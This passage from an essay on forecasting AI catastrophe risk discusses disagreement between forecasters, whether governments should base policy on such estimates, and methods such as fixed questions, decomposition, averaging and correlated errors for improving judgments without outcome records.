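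The groups' estimates for the distant future were much closer. Skeptics gave a median chance of 30 percent, and concerned participants 40 percent, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) also emphasizes that even some skeptics see a real chance of catastrophe on that timescale. The thousand-year question covers more outcomes as well as more time, so the skeptics' estimate for extinction alone may be well below 30 percent. Still, their answers show that a person can call the danger this century negligible without thinking that AI is safe.

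### Whether governments should use these numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think that governments should not base policy on estimates like these. Governments have to choose which dangers to prepare for, and they don't spend much on the possibility of an alien invasion. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that, to be legitimate, a government that restricts what people may do must give them a justification they could accept. Banning companies from publishing powerful AI models for anyone to download burdens the companies and their users, and the government can't justify that burden with an estimate of the risk when other reasonable people's estimates are a hundred times lower. They prefer policies that would be worth having even if the risk were tiny.

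The argument about legitimacy is strong against a probability given without reasons, and stronger against an intuition that nobody can explain. It is weaker against an estimate derived from stated premises, because the people a policy would burden can at least see the reasons and dispute them. Uncertainty does not favor inaction either. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that restrictive policies would probably increase the danger, but that is also a forecast about something unprecedented, and no track record supports it.

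A very uncertain estimate can still be good enough for a particular decision. If a precaution is worth its cost whenever the risk is above 0.1 percent, estimates of 0.38 and 3 percent lead to the same choice. When the institute asked tournament participants how they would spend an extra $10,000 on preventing such disasters, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. The two groups would reach different decisions about a more expensive precaution that was worth taking only if the risk was above 1 percent.

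Governments could also ask for a range. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from a research center at Georgetown University, argues that most of the uncertainty about AI comes from ignorance rather than chance. It uses the example of a die with a star on one side, no star on two, and three sides that nobody has seen. The probability of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and could be as high as 4/6. CSET recommends reporting both numbers, which it calls belief and plausibility. Two forecasters with the same evidence might answer 1/6 and 4/6 because one is giving the lower bound and the other the upper. For AI, however, someone must still judge how much is unknown.

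### Methods that need no record of outcomes

Some of the methods that improved judgment in other fields can be used without knowing the outcomes. The easiest to adopt is a fixed question, with the same event, date and scale for everyone. This removes differences that come only from wording, and those can be enormous. In a public survey connected with the tournament, the median estimate of extinction risk was about 5 percent when people answered in percentages, and 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds after seeing examples of rare events. Experts and superforecasters may be less easily swayed, but the institute did not test them this way.

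People can also rate the parts of a question separately and combine the ratings by a rule chosen in advance. This prevents judges from weighting the same consideration heavily one day and lightly the next, and makes an overall impression less likely to influence their rating of every part. They have to rate the parts before reaching an overall verdict, and ideally different people would rate different parts. If the ratings will be multiplied, each rater also needs to know which earlier steps to assume. For comparing 20 plans to make AI safe, adding up equally weighted ratings would avoid accumulating errors, but it would only rank the plans, not show whether the best one was good enough.

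Averaging several people's estimates reduces their individual errors, including those caused by passing moods. The type of average matters when people disagree as much as they do about AI. The ordinary average of 20 percent and 0.12 percent is about 10 percent, but the geometric average, the square root of their product, is about 1.5 percent. The type of average should also be chosen before anyone sees the estimates, because someone who chooses it afterward can pick the answer they prefer.

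A model of the judge would reduce one person's inconsistency. A single question about AI doesn't provide enough data to fit one, but a researcher could describe 100 imaginary futures that differ in, say, the speed of progress, the number of competing companies and how often safeguards had failed in tests. A judge would estimate the risk in each, and the researcher would fit a formula to the answers. The formula would then give the same estimate for the real situation whatever the judge's mood. It would also show the weights that Carlsmith and the superforecasters found hard to discuss. But Goldberg's models improved on his psychologists because the psychologists' weights were partly right, while the models of the pathologists were as useless as the pathologists' own verdicts. Nobody knows whether anyone's weights for AI risk are partly right.

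None of these methods corrects an error that all the judges share. Suppose each judge's error has a variance of v, and the errors have an average correlation of c with one another. The error in the average of n judges then has a variance of

v × (c + (1 − c)/n)

If judges' errors are unrelated, averaging ten judges' estimates reduces the variance of the error by 90 percent. If the correlation between their errors is .5, averaging ten reduces it by only 45 percent, and no number of judges can reduce it by more than half. People who judge AI risk read many of the same arguments and have all seen the same few years of advanced AI, so their errors are probably substantially correlated. If they share a mistaken view of how future AI systems will behave, adding more judges will make the average more stable but won't correct the mistake.
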